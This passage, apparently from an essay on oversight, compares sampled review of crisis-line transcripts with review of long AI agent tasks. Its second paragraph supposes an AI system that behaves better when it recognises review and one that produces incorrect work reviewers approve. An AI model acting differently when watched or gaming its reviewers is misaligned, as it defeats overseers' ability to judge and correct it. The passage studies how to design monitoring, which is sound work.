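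An AI agent that misreads an instruction early in a long task may take hundreds of reasonable-looking steps towards the wrong result. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of those steps could miss the original error, just as a clinician who reads isolated transcripts can miss a user's gradual decline. Sampling whole tasks would work better, although each review would take longer.

Finally, a sample is representative only if the system behaves the same way whether or not someone will review its work. Crisis line responders know that a monitor may be listening, and may take more care because of it. An AI system that could recognise when it was under review might do the same, which would make the reviewed sample look better than the rest. Choosing transcripts at random after the conversations have ended removes the most obvious cue that a conversation will be reviewed. Random selection doesn't help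 if the system has learned to produce incorrect work that reviewers approve, and the evidence from crisis lines and chatbots can't show how often reviewers would notice the errors.
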